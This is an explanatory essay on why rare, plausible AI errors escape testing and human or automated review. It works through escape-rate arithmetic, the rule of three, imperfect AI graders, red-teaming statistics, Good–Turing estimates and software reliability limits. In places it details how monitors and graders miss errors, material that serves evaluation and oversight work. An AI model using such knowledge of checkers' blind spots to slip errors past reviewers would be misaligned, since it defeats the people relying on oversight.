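# Why rare and plausible errors defeat testing more than frequent obvious ones

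## What makes an error hard to catch

People who rely on an AI system have two main defences against its mistakes. Before release, the developer tests the system by running it on a set of inputs and having a *grader* (a person, a program or another model) decide which outputs count as failures. Once the system is in use, a person or a program checks its outputs in real work, ideally before anyone acts on them. Editors, auditors and factory inspectors did both jobs long before AI, and some of the theory comes from them.

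A common worry is that replacing an AI system with one that makes fewer errors can let more errors, or more harmful ones, get past these defences, because the remaining errors seldom turn up in tests, look like correct work, or occur where nobody expects them. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarising work by the business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, describes modern AI tools as failing "rarely, but unpredictably". It recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over systems that are equally reliable everywhere.

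That claim mixes four properties of errors: frequency, visibility, predictability and harm. Each can vary independently of the others. Nearly every reader will notice when a chatbot suggests glue as a pizza topping, however rare that mistake is, while a wrong digit in a drug dose may get past several careful readers. Safety engineers already assess most of these properties separately. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method common in hospitals and industry, a team scores each possible failure for severity, probability and how easily someone would notice it, then multiplies the scores.

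### Terms

The *error rate* is the share of outputs that are wrong or harmful, over a stated set of inputs. The inputs matter because developers measure errors over the *test distribution*, the mix of inputs in their tests, while users encounter them over the *use distribution*, the mix that arrives after release. The rate depends just as much on what counts as wrong. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes from three AI scribes, programs that listen to medical consultations and write them up. The share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed.

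The *detection rate* is the chance that a check catches an error when one is present, and the *miss rate* is one minus this. An *escaped error* is one that no check caught. A *plausible error* looks like correct work to the person or program checking it, so its detection rate is low. Whether an error is plausible depends on the checker. For example, a tired programmer may miss a misplaced bracket that a compiler would easily catch.

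Researchers cannot measure the miss rate from ordinary work, because nobody can count the errors that nobody noticed, so they plant errors of their own. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports on an AI checker that looked for 90 mistakes planted in AI research papers. The checker found 60% of them, doing best on formulas (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%). A *sentinel task* is a task with a known, planted error, mixed into ordinary work to test or reward the checker. Yin, Su and Li (2026) use the term for their payment scheme in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

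*Predictable errors* cluster in inputs or conditions that someone can recognise beforehand. *Unpredictable errors* are scattered or follow no known pattern. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes human errors as predictable because they cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, where the person will often admit to not knowing. It describes the language models of the time as making mistakes at seemingly random points, with full confidence.

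Rarity on its own is mostly a problem for testing. A failure that occurs once in a million outputs will probably not appear in ten thousand tests, and the number of tests a developer needs grows as the error rate shrinks. Someone who checks every output in use can still catch a rare error if it is obvious and they are still paying attention. Plausibility weakens both testing and checking. The checker lets the error through, and the grader in testing records it as a success, which makes the measured error rate too low.

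*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing cannot be enough for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. Developers build agents to act flexibly, so nobody can list every sequence of actions and every failure in advance, and somebody has to judge an agent's behaviour while it runs. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), although a limited amount of expensive human oversight will probably prevent harm in the average case, it may still fail to prevent serious harm from rare failures. The paper proposes giving much of the checking to cheaper AI monitors, which can look at far more outputs but judge each one less accurately.

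### Visibility and the number of errors that escape

Yin and colleagues give the basic relation. The final output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the checker then fails to catch it, so

escaped errors per output = error rate × miss rate.

Suppose every output from two systems is checked. System A errs in 1% of outputs, and checkers catch 99% of its errors, so errors escape in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of outputs, or 1 in 10,000. System B errs in only 0.1% of outputs, but its errors look more like correct work and checkers catch half of them. Errors therefore escape in 0.1% × 50% = 0.05% of its outputs, or 5 in 10,000, which is five times System A's rate even though System B errs a tenth as often.

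The organisation that runs these systems, however, would see only the errors its checkers catch, which out of 10,000 outputs are 99 from System A and 5 from System B. By that count, the only one available to managers, B looks about twenty times better. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) argues that institutions in general get this kind of feedback from the errors reviewers detect, but not from the ones they miss.

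How general is the reversal? Write $p_0$ and $m_0$ for the old system's error rate and miss rate, and $p_1$ and $m_1$ for the new one's. Escapes rise only if $p_1 m_1 > p_0 m_0$, which rearranges to

$$m_0 < \frac{p_1}{p_0}\, m_1.$$

In the example the right-hand side is 0.1 × 50% = 5%, and System A's miss rate of 1% is well below it. Because no miss rate can exceed 100%, the right-hand side can never exceed $p_1/p_0$. After a tenfold fall in errors, then, more errors can escape than before only if checkers used to miss fewer than 10%. If they had missed 20% of System A's errors, 20 in every 10,000 outputs would have carried an escaped error. System B makes only 10 errors in every 10,000 outputs, so fewer would escape even if nobody checked it.

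This limits the claim. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* missed 40% of the planted mistakes. With a miss rate that high, any improvement that cuts errors by more than a factor of 2.5 reduces escapes, even if the checker misses every remaining error. The reversal is a risk where checking already works very well, which unfortunately tends to be where people have come to depend on it.

Financial auditors reason with the same two factors. *AS 1101*, a standard from the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of US public companies, says the risk of a wrong audit opinion depends on the risk that the accounts contain a material misstatement and the risk that the auditor's procedures fail to detect it. The higher the first risk, the lower the second needs to be. The rule therefore lets auditors accept a higher risk of missing errors when errors are rarer. This is harmless as long as the miss rate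 grows no faster than the error rate shrinks. But between System A and System B, the error rate fell tenfold while the miss rate rose fiftyfold.

In manufacturing, inspection by sampling can let more defects out when fewer come in. In the example in *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from NIST's statistics handbook, an inspector draws 52 items from each large lot. If three or fewer are defective, the lot passes. Otherwise the inspector examines the whole lot and replaces the bad items. When 12% of incoming items are defective, only 11.5% of lots pass on the sample alone, and 1.38% of outgoing items are defective. When 6% of incoming items are defective, 62% of lots pass, and 3.72% of outgoing items are defective. Each defective item is as visible as before, but fewer samples contain enough of them to trigger a full inspection. The effect has a limit here too, since if 1% of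 incoming items are defective, no more than 1% of outgoing items can be.

The miss rate can also depend on the reviewer. Reviewers may relax as errors become rare, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) adds that people who hand their work to a capable system lose the practice they need to notice its mistakes. System B's advantage disappears even if neither effect occurs.

Volume is one of two further quantities that can loosen the 10% limit. Naito calculates undetected errors per period by multiplying the number of outputs by the error rate and the miss rate, and notes that failures increase if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. If an organisation responds to a tenfold drop in the error rate by using the system for ten times as much work, the total number of errors stays the same, and any rise in the miss rate then increases the number that go undetected.

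The other is harm. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) assigns each escaped defect an amount of downstream harm, so expected harm per output is the error rate times the miss rate times the average harm per escape. System B's five escapes do the same damage as System A's one if each does a fifth as much. Averages can mislead, because checkers who catch every misspelling and miss every wrong dose have an excellent detection rate. When some errors are much more harmful than others, expected harm has to be calculated for each kind separately and then summed. This matters most with a *heavy tail*, where very many rare kinds of failure together account for much of the total risk.

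### Predictability and where to look

So far the checkers have looked at everything. Usually they can't afford to, and then it matters whether they know where the errors are.

Suppose reviewers have time to check 5% of cases and catch 90% of the errors in them. Model A errs in 1% of cases, and all its errors fall within a recognisable 5% of inputs. The reviewers check those inputs and miss a tenth of the errors, so 0.1% of all cases have an uncaught error. Model B errs in only 0.2% of cases, but its errors are spread evenly across all inputs. The reviewers now see only 5% of the errors and catch 90% of those, or 4.5% of the total. About 0.19% of all cases have an uncaught error, nearly twice as many as with Model A.

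When reviewers check only part of the work, the overall miss rate is one minus the product of the share of errors they look at and the share of those they detect. It rises when errors are harder to predict, because reviewers look at fewer of them, and when errors are harder to see, because reviewers detect fewer of those they look at.

| Per 10,000 outputs | Errors | Caught | Escaped | Overall miss rate |
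|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A (visible errors, full review) | 100 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| System B (plausible errors, full review) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Model A (predictable errors, 5% review) | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Model B (unpredictable errors, 5% review) | 20 | 0.9 | 19.1 | 95.5% |

The claim has a similar limit here. Model A's error rate is 1%, and Model B would do better than Model A if its own rate fell below about 0.105%, even with errors that nobody could predict. At 0.2%, reviewers would have to read about 56% of Model B's cases to match Model A, which is eleven times the budget.

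*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) proves an exact formula for the error rate among answers that go out unreviewed. If a share $b$ of answers goes to review and that share contains a fraction $R$ of all errors, this rate is the original error rate times $(1-R)/(1-b)$. For Model B, $R$ equals $b$, so the multiplier is 1 and the unreviewed answers are no safer than without review. For Model A, $R$ is 1, so the unreviewed answers contain no errors.

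Their experiments also show that how well an overseer can predict errors depends on the signal available. They had three open language models solve mathematics problems and then judge their own answers. They chose answers for review using either the model's own verdict score or a probe, a small classifier they trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity. With 5% of answers reviewed, the probe caught more of the errors than the verdict score did in all six combinations of model and problem set, by between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points. The probe ranked errors less well when they applied it to the other problem set, where the model's settings also differed. An overseer with better tools may therefore be able to partly predict errors that look random to another overseer, but those tools need to be tested on the task they will be used for.

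Systems with nearly equal error rates can need different amounts of review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents audit patient records, and a policy decided which audits to accept and which to send to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet the same target of 76% for human and AI together, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. The gap comes from one kind of work and one type of review policy, so it is weak evidence about which model is easier to oversee elsewhere.

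When the overseer is a person without a probe, that person must also be able to learn the pattern of errors. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the division between the inputs a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. They ask how briefly the boundary can be described and how cleanly that description separates errors from successes. Online workers played a game in which they could accept an AI's label for an object, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or decline it and get nothing. When the AI erred only on objects that fitted a simple description, workers chose better with practice, even if it sometimes got those objects right. When it also erred on 15% of the other objects, the share who chose well stayed near half. The task was artificial and each condition had only 25 workers, but the players had no labelling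 skill to fall back on, so the game isolates how well people can learn when an AI errs.

An update can also change the pattern of errors that people have learned. In another experiment with the same game, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through. Workers whose new version made new kinds of error did worse than workers who kept the old version, while those whose new version made none did better. Part of the loss was temporary, because workers began to learn the new pattern. Mistakes made during that relearning would do more harm in a hospital. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who has learned to trust a 95% accurate system on elderly patients, and then receives a 98% accurate one whose errors fall on exactly those patients.

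Misjudging where a system fails can raise its error rate, because people choose what to use it for. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) compares a model that can do only arithmetic with one that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it handle multivariable calculus may reasonably assume that it can do the easier single-variable kind, and use it for all three subjects. If that user's questions divide equally among the three, a third of the answers are wrong, while the first model's user sticks to arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. The second model would still score at least as well as the first on any fixed test. The test would miss the problem because the questions people ask a model depend on what they believe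 it can do.

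## How many tests a rare error takes

Tests can reveal only the errors that happen to occur in them. If a system errs on a share $p$ of inputs, a randomly drawn test passes with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent tests all pass with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

An error that occurs in 1% of outputs is almost certain to appear in 1,000 tests. The chance that it doesn't is $0.99^{1000}$, about 1 in 23,000. If the error is ten times rarer, occurring on average once per thousand outputs, the system has a $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, chance of passing all 1,000 tests.

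### The rule of three

The same formula gives the limit that a clean result supports. Take the error rate at which $n$ clean tests in a row would happen only 5% of the time, so that $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which leaves

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ independent tests produce no failure, the error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. After 100 operations with no deaths, a surgeon can rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

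Solving the equation without the approximation gives $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is 9.5% rather than 10% for 30 tests and even closer to $3/n$ for larger numbers. This exact version is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also covers tests in which something went wrong. If $k$ of $n$ tests fail, the upper limit is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

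At that error rate, $k$ or fewer failures would turn up just 5% of the time. For small rates the limit is about $4.7/n$ after one failure and $6.3/n$ after two. A developer who wants to show an error rate below 0.1% therefore needs 3,000 tests if none may fail, or about 4,700 if the plan allows one failure. (Software packages often report a two-sided interval, whose upper end after no failures is $3.7/n$.)

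If one system passes 1,000 tests and another passes 10,000, the second has a limit ten times lower only because it was tested more. Both may be flawless, or the first may be better, so the limit is not an estimate of the error rate.

### Test counts and daily use

OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By November, ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users, who generated 1.5 billion images a week, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with product lead Adam Fry. That is about 214 million images a day, not counting text. The last column of the table uses this figure as a low estimate of a popular system's daily output.

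| Error rate | Chance that 1,000 tests show no failure | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence | Clean tests needed for 99% confidence | Errors a day in 214 million outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 | 460 | 2,140,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | 4,600 | 214,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | 46,000 | 21,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 | 460,000 | 2,140 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 3 million | 4.6 million | 214 |

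To support a claim that a system's error rate is at most 1 in a million, a developer needs three million tests without a failure. ChatGPT's users generate that many images in about 20 minutes. At that volume, a system with an error rate of exactly 1 in a million would still make 214 errors a day.

Measuring a rare error rate takes many more tests than bounding it. The standard error of a rate $p$ measured over $n$ tests is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use this to show that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million tests. That is more than 30 times the 300,000 clean tests that would bound it. They avoid most of these tests through importance sampling, testing more often where failures are likely and then reweighting the results.

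### Conditions on a clean result

All of this holds only under the strict conditions that Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) set out for safety-critical software in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. The tests must be independent, the failure probability must stay constant, future inputs must follow the same distribution as the tested ones, and someone must detect every failure.

They use "the same distribution" to mean an identical one, and they give an example of why a similar one isn't enough. Some software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. The operating history that a buyer sees usually won't include that combination. If the buyer's own use matches the history in every other way but occasionally includes the combination, the software will fail each time, however long and free of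 failures the history was.

Independence is hard to judge because it depends on what counts as one test. For an operating system, Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything between start-up and shut-down as a single input, since what happens early in a session can affect what happens later. By the same reasoning, a chatbot conversation of 50 messages is one test. Similarly, if a developer asks 100 questions in ten wordings each, and the system fails on either all ten wordings of a question or none, the 1,000 tests give only as much information as 100. If no test fails, the upper limit on the error rate is then 3% rather than 0.3%.

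The rule also fails if a developer keeps retesting until the system passes. A system with an error rate of 0.1% gets through 3,000 tests without a failure about 5% of the time. Suppose that after each failed run, its developer applies a fix that does nothing and tests again on 3,000 new inputs. The chance of at least one clean run within 20 attempts is 64%, and that run on its own would look like good evidence that the error rate is below 0.1%.

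### Graders that miss errors

Plausible errors break the condition that someone detects every failure. If the grader notices a share $s$ of the errors, a test records a failure with probability $sp$ instead of $p$. The chance of a clean record becomes $(1-sp)^n$, and the same steps as before give

$$p \approx \frac{3}{sn}.$$

When $s$ is one half, a 0.1% error goes unnoticed in 1,000 tests 61% of the time, compared with 37% with a perfect grader. The developer needs 6,000 clean tests instead of 3,000 to support the same claim.

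The developer can double the number of tests, but more tests with the same grader can't show whether a clean record means that errors are rare or well hidden, because the results depend only on the product $sp$. A system that errs once in 10,000 outputs, checked by a perfect grader, produces the same rate of detected errors as one that errs once in 100 outputs, checked by a grader who notices 1% of its errors. The developer has to measure $s$ independently, for instance by planting errors, and the errors used must be like the ones that remain. A detection rate measured on obvious errors will be too high for plausible ones, and the resulting limit on the error rate will be too low.

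Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand, and the automated gate that decided whether its test conversations passed. In one batch the gate passed all 100 conversations. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations, such as mishandled order confirmations. If the gate had caught every failure, 100 passes would limit the failure rate to 3%. But it caught none of the 23 defects, so by the rule of three its detection rate $s$ was below about 13%. With $s$ at 13%, the limit rises to 23%, and if $s$ was zero there is no limit.

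Most of the defects escaped because of how the test handled the AI grader's findings, not because the grader missed them. The grader noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. The scoring sheet had no category for most of these problems, so the grader filed nearly all of them under "brand voice". The gate ignored brand voice scores and responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. In a sample-size calculation, $s$ therefore has to cover the whole path from noticing an error to recording a failure. Zhang and colleagues designed their test conversations to include many of the defects that the gate handled worst, so a detection rate this low may not be typical.

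Human graders miss some defects too. Zhang and colleagues had two people separately read 80 conversations. One flagged 15 and the other 9, including 8 that both flagged. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reader had missed a real defect.

### False alarms

Graders also flag some correct outputs. These false alarms are a nuisance when errors are frequent, but can far outnumber the real finds when errors are rare. If 1 in 100,000 outputs contains an error, a million outputs contain 10. A grader who notices half the errors and flags 1 in 1,000 correct outputs would find 5 of those errors and raise about 1,000 false alarms, or about 200 for each real find.

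If $p$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $s$ is the share of those errors that the grader catches, and $f$ is the share of correct outputs that it flags, the number of false alarms per real find is about $f/(sp)$. Halving either $p$ or $s$ doubles this number, so it grows as errors become rarer or harder to see. Kucharski works through a milder case in *Small hallucinations, big problems*. A language model searches each day's news for an event that happens on one day in 1,000. It misses the event 1% of the time when it happens and reports it on 1% of the days when it doesn't. Ten out of eleven of its reports are false.

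The rule of three applies only when there are zero failures, and a grader like this one will almost never return zero flags. In 300,000 tests it would raise about 300 false alarms and flag one or two real errors. The number of false alarms varies by about 17 between runs, far more than the real errors add, so you can't tell from the total whether there were any. Someone has to check whether each flag is real. That person has a detection rate too, so $s$ becomes the grader's rate multiplied by the person's. If the person dismisses a tenth of the real errors the grader flagged, $s$ falls from 50% to 45%.

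### Correcting for an imperfect grader

A developer who knows how often a grader errs can try to correct the total instead of reviewing each flag. The share of outputs flagged, $q$, consists of real finds and false alarms:

$$q = sp + f(1-p).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for failure rates:

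$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

If a grader flags 10% of outputs, catches only a fifth of the errors and never raises a false alarm, the corrected error rate is 10% / 0.2 = 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes this correction for AI graders. It estimates the share of errors caught ($s$) and the false-alarm rate ($f$) from a calibration set, a sample of outputs already known to be right or wrong.

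For common errors this can work well. For rare ones it usually fails, mainly because $q$ and $f$ are then almost equal and the answer depends on the small difference between them. If the measured flag rate is below the measured false-alarm rate, the corrected error rate is negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI systems that recommend products, three of the four corrected rates for a film dataset were negative because how often the grader wrongly raised or withheld a flag was estimated from only three labelled items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. Its classifier was wrong on 3 of 94 negative cases, so any flag rate under 3.2% is corrected to zero, whatever the true rate is.

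More calibration data would help, but the developer would again need a very large number of checked outputs. To correct an error rate of 1 in 100,000, the developer must know the false-alarm rate $f$ at least that precisely. By the rule of three, just showing that $f$ is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 outputs that someone has confirmed are correct, with no alarms from the grader.

The correction divides by $s - f$, so it also becomes unstable when the grader flags wrong outputs hardly more often than correct ones. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance of the corrected rate grows with $1/(s-f)^2$. When Mistral Large graded another language model's answers to biology questions, Fiedler measured a difference of only 0.094, with a 95% interval that included zero, so the corrected rate could take almost any value.

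Finally, the grader's detection and false-alarm rates may change from one model to the next. On the same biology questions, Mistral Large was much better at grading Qwen 2.5 than at grading Gemma 3: $s-f$ was 0.382 for Qwen and 0.094 for Gemma. Fiedler found that reusing one model's calibration for another can produce a confident conclusion that the worse model is better. This is a serious problem when a new system's errors are more plausible than the old one's. Checkers caught 99% of System A's errors but only half of System B's. If the same rates apply in testing, with no false alarms, a developer who calibrates the grader on A and then tests B would see failures in 0.05% of outputs, divide by 99%, and report an error rate of about 0.05%, when the true rate is 0.1%.

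Zhang and colleagues show that if the grader flags nothing ($q = 0$), the correction formula can only return zero or a negative number, even for the batch in which people had confirmed 23 defects. Fixing this requires evidence from outside the grader.

### What searching for failures adds

Random testing is an inefficient way to find rare failures, and no number of passed tests can prove that there are none. In *red-teaming*, people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make a system fail. A single such input proves that the failure exists and gives developers a concrete example to study when fixing it.

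The attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, differs from the error rate in use because a red team weights inputs by how likely they seem to cause a failure, while the error rate weights them by how often users send them. Suppose 150 of 500 attempts succeed, a rate of 30%. If users send inputs of that kind once in a million messages, the failure occurs in about 3 of every 10 million messages. If they send them once in a hundred, it occurs in about 3 of every 1,000. The red team would get the same results in both cases, and making 5,000 attempts instead of 500 would not distinguish them. To estimate an error rate from a search, testers must know how much more often they tried each kind of input than users send it, as importance sampling requires.

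Success rates are hard to compare even with each other. If a single attempt works 1% of the time, a team that counts a success whenever any of 100 independent attempts works will report 63%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published claims about which system is safer rest on this kind of mismatched comparison. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) covers the statistics for rare events and distinguishes the gaps in red-team evidence that more data would close from those that it would not.

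If a team's search finds no failures in $n$ independent attempts, and each attempt was at least as likely to cause a failure as a random user's input, the result supports the $3/n$ limit and probably a much lower one. That assumption about likelihood is reasonable for failures the team had in mind but poor for failures nobody thought of, because a team concentrating on dangerous requests may test ordinary tasks, such as converting recipe quantities, less often than users request them. If the concern is a deliberate attacker, the mix of ordinary inputs matters less, and a skilled search is closer to the real threat than a random sample would be.

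### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

When failures have a heavy tail, a developer can repair every kind that the tests found and still release a system with plenty of others. Surprisingly, the tests contain some information about the kinds they missed. The Good–Turing estimate is

$$\text{chance that the next test reveals a new kind} \approx \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once in $n$ tests. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during the Second World War while working on the German navy's Enigma codes.

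The estimate works because a future test is in nearly the same position as a test removed from the set, except that it follows $n$ tests instead of $n-1$. A removed test's result is of a kind found nowhere else in the set exactly when that kind occurred once. So if you remove each test in turn, the share whose results would be new given all the others is $f_1/n$. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews the proof that, on average, the estimate is too high by no more than $1/n$.

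The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks the estimate in a simulation of the Enigma problem. In 2,000 draws, 802 three-letter keys appeared only once, which gives an estimate of $802/2{,}000 = 40.1\%$. In 1,000 further draws, 41.2% of the keys had not appeared in the original 2,000.

Suppose an AI system fails 60 of 10,000 tests, an observed error rate of 0.6%, and a developer sorts the failures into 25 kinds, 12 of which occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure is $12/10{,}000 = 0.12\%$. If the developer repairs all 25 kinds completely and breaks nothing else, the error rate should fall to about 0.12%. At 214 million outputs a day, that leaves roughly 257,000 daily errors, all of kinds that had not appeared in testing.

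The estimate is rough, since a count of 12 can easily vary by three or four through chance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* quotes a theorem that applies to any mix of kinds, but it guarantees only that, with 95% confidence, the estimate from 10,000 independent tests is within about 5 percentage points of the truth. With a margin that wide, an estimate of 0.12% supports very little on its own. The estimate also depends on how the developer sorts failures. It rises to 0.6% if each of the 60 failures counts as its own kind, because all of them are then singletons, and falls to zero if they all count as one kind.

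Researchers have begun to adapt the method to AI. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) estimates how much of a system's use will occur in conditions that appear in the data fewer than a chosen number of times. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound on the probability of unseen failures. Unlike guarantees for a fixed number of tests, this bound stays valid when testers look at the results as they arrive and decide when to stop.

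### Residual risk in software fuzzing

The method has been tested most thoroughly in *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to software and watches for crashes. A fuzzer may run for weeks without finding a vulnerability, and applying Good–Turing to vulnerabilities would then give $0/n$. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) instead counts behaviours, such as the path each input takes through the code. It treats them as an ecologist treats species in a rainforest, using the rare ones already found to estimate how many remain undiscovered.

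The estimate then gives an upper limit on the *residual risk*, the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability. Each path's inputs can be split into two species, those that expose a vulnerability and those that don't. If no test has exposed a vulnerability, every exposing species is still undiscovered, so the chance of hitting any undiscovered species is at least as large as the chance of hitting an exposing one. Because no test failed, the split also leaves the number of species seen once unchanged.

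Böhme tested the approach by fuzzing six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months and found reasonably low bias. His *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies such a figure only to the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient finds something the tester missed.

The limit can be very loose. One input often reaches many pieces of code at once, so their counts rise together instead of independently. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth input enters a new region of a program, and the number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reach at least one such element. There are 3, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, this method cut the typical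 error in estimating the chance of new behaviour to about a fifth. On four programs with known bugs, however, the improved estimate was still tens to hundreds of times the actual chance of finding a new bug, because most new behaviour is harmless. Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, but a developer who waited for the estimate to fall below a target would test for far longer than necessary.

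An adaptive search can cause the opposite error. Many modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and build further inputs from it, so the chance of finding a given bug rises during the search. Böhme had reported good results in 2018 even with such a fuzzer, but Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk. An engineer who relied on them might stop the search orders of magnitude too early. Estimators designed for adaptive search have so far had mixed results. In Lee and Böhme's experiments, one of them was too low by a factor of at least 100 on all eight programs, while two others were typically too high by a factor of between 10 and 1,000.

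Human red-teamers also adapt, which makes $f_1/n$ hard to interpret when $n$ counts their attempts. If a team keeps using an approach it knows works, it will mostly record repeats, and the estimate will fall although the system is no safer. A team that learns as it goes may become more likely to find a new error just when, judging by its log, few seem to remain. For an estimate that applies to ordinary use, the developer needs independent samples of the inputs that users send.

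Even with perfect sampling, the estimate covers only failures that the grader can detect. Böhme limits his guarantee to vulnerabilities that the fuzzer's crash detection can identify. In the example with 25 kinds of failure, a 26th kind that always looked like correct work could have occurred in 100 of the 10,000 tests. The grader would have passed all 100, and the estimate would still be 0.12%.

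## What software failure records and reliability theory show

Aircraft engineers encountered these sample sizes decades before chatbot testers did. A common requirement for the most critical systems on a civil airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is less extravagant than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

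Software fails because of *faults*, mistakes in the program that cause a failure only when a particular input triggers them. Unlike the wear on a turbine blade, these faults are there from the first day. The same input will usually trigger the same fault every time, but nobody knows when that input will next arrive, so engineers describe software failures with probabilities, as they do mechanical ones.

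### Testing for a billion hours

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated for NASA how long it would take to confirm by testing that a system fails no more than once per billion hours. A system with that failure rate runs for a billion hours, on average, before it fails, which is about 114,000 years on one machine. Ten machines tested at once would need 11,400 years, and critical systems are so expensive that testers rarely have more than ten. Even then the testers would have seen only one failure, which is a poor basis for estimating a rate. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that the rate is below one per billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine.

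One possible shortcut is to use the history of debugging. The failure rate falls as engineers fix faults, and a *reliability growth model* fits a curve to that fall and extends it. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth, and the fitted curve fell by about three quarters with each fix.

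A flight control system that handles ten inputs a second, and is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights, needs a failure probability per input below $2.78 \times 10^{-15}$. The curve reaches that level after 23 fixes, but engineers can fix a fault only after it appears, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, even on the generous assumption that the curve stays accurate so far beyond the data.

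The waiting time shrinks if the system handles few inputs and testers can run them quickly. If the system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure is 1.3 years for the same flight requirement. Butler and Finelli doubted that this helps much with real-time systems, because slower systems usually need longer for each input and someone has to decide whether each output is right.

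### Separately written versions

Engineers protect against hardware failure by installing spare components, and the same idea has been attractive for software. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail on the same input is about

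$$3 \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 3 \times 10^{-12}.$$

If the versions failed independently, testers could measure each version's failure rate with a few million tests and then calculate a system failure rate they could never measure directly. At one input per second, the system would have about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

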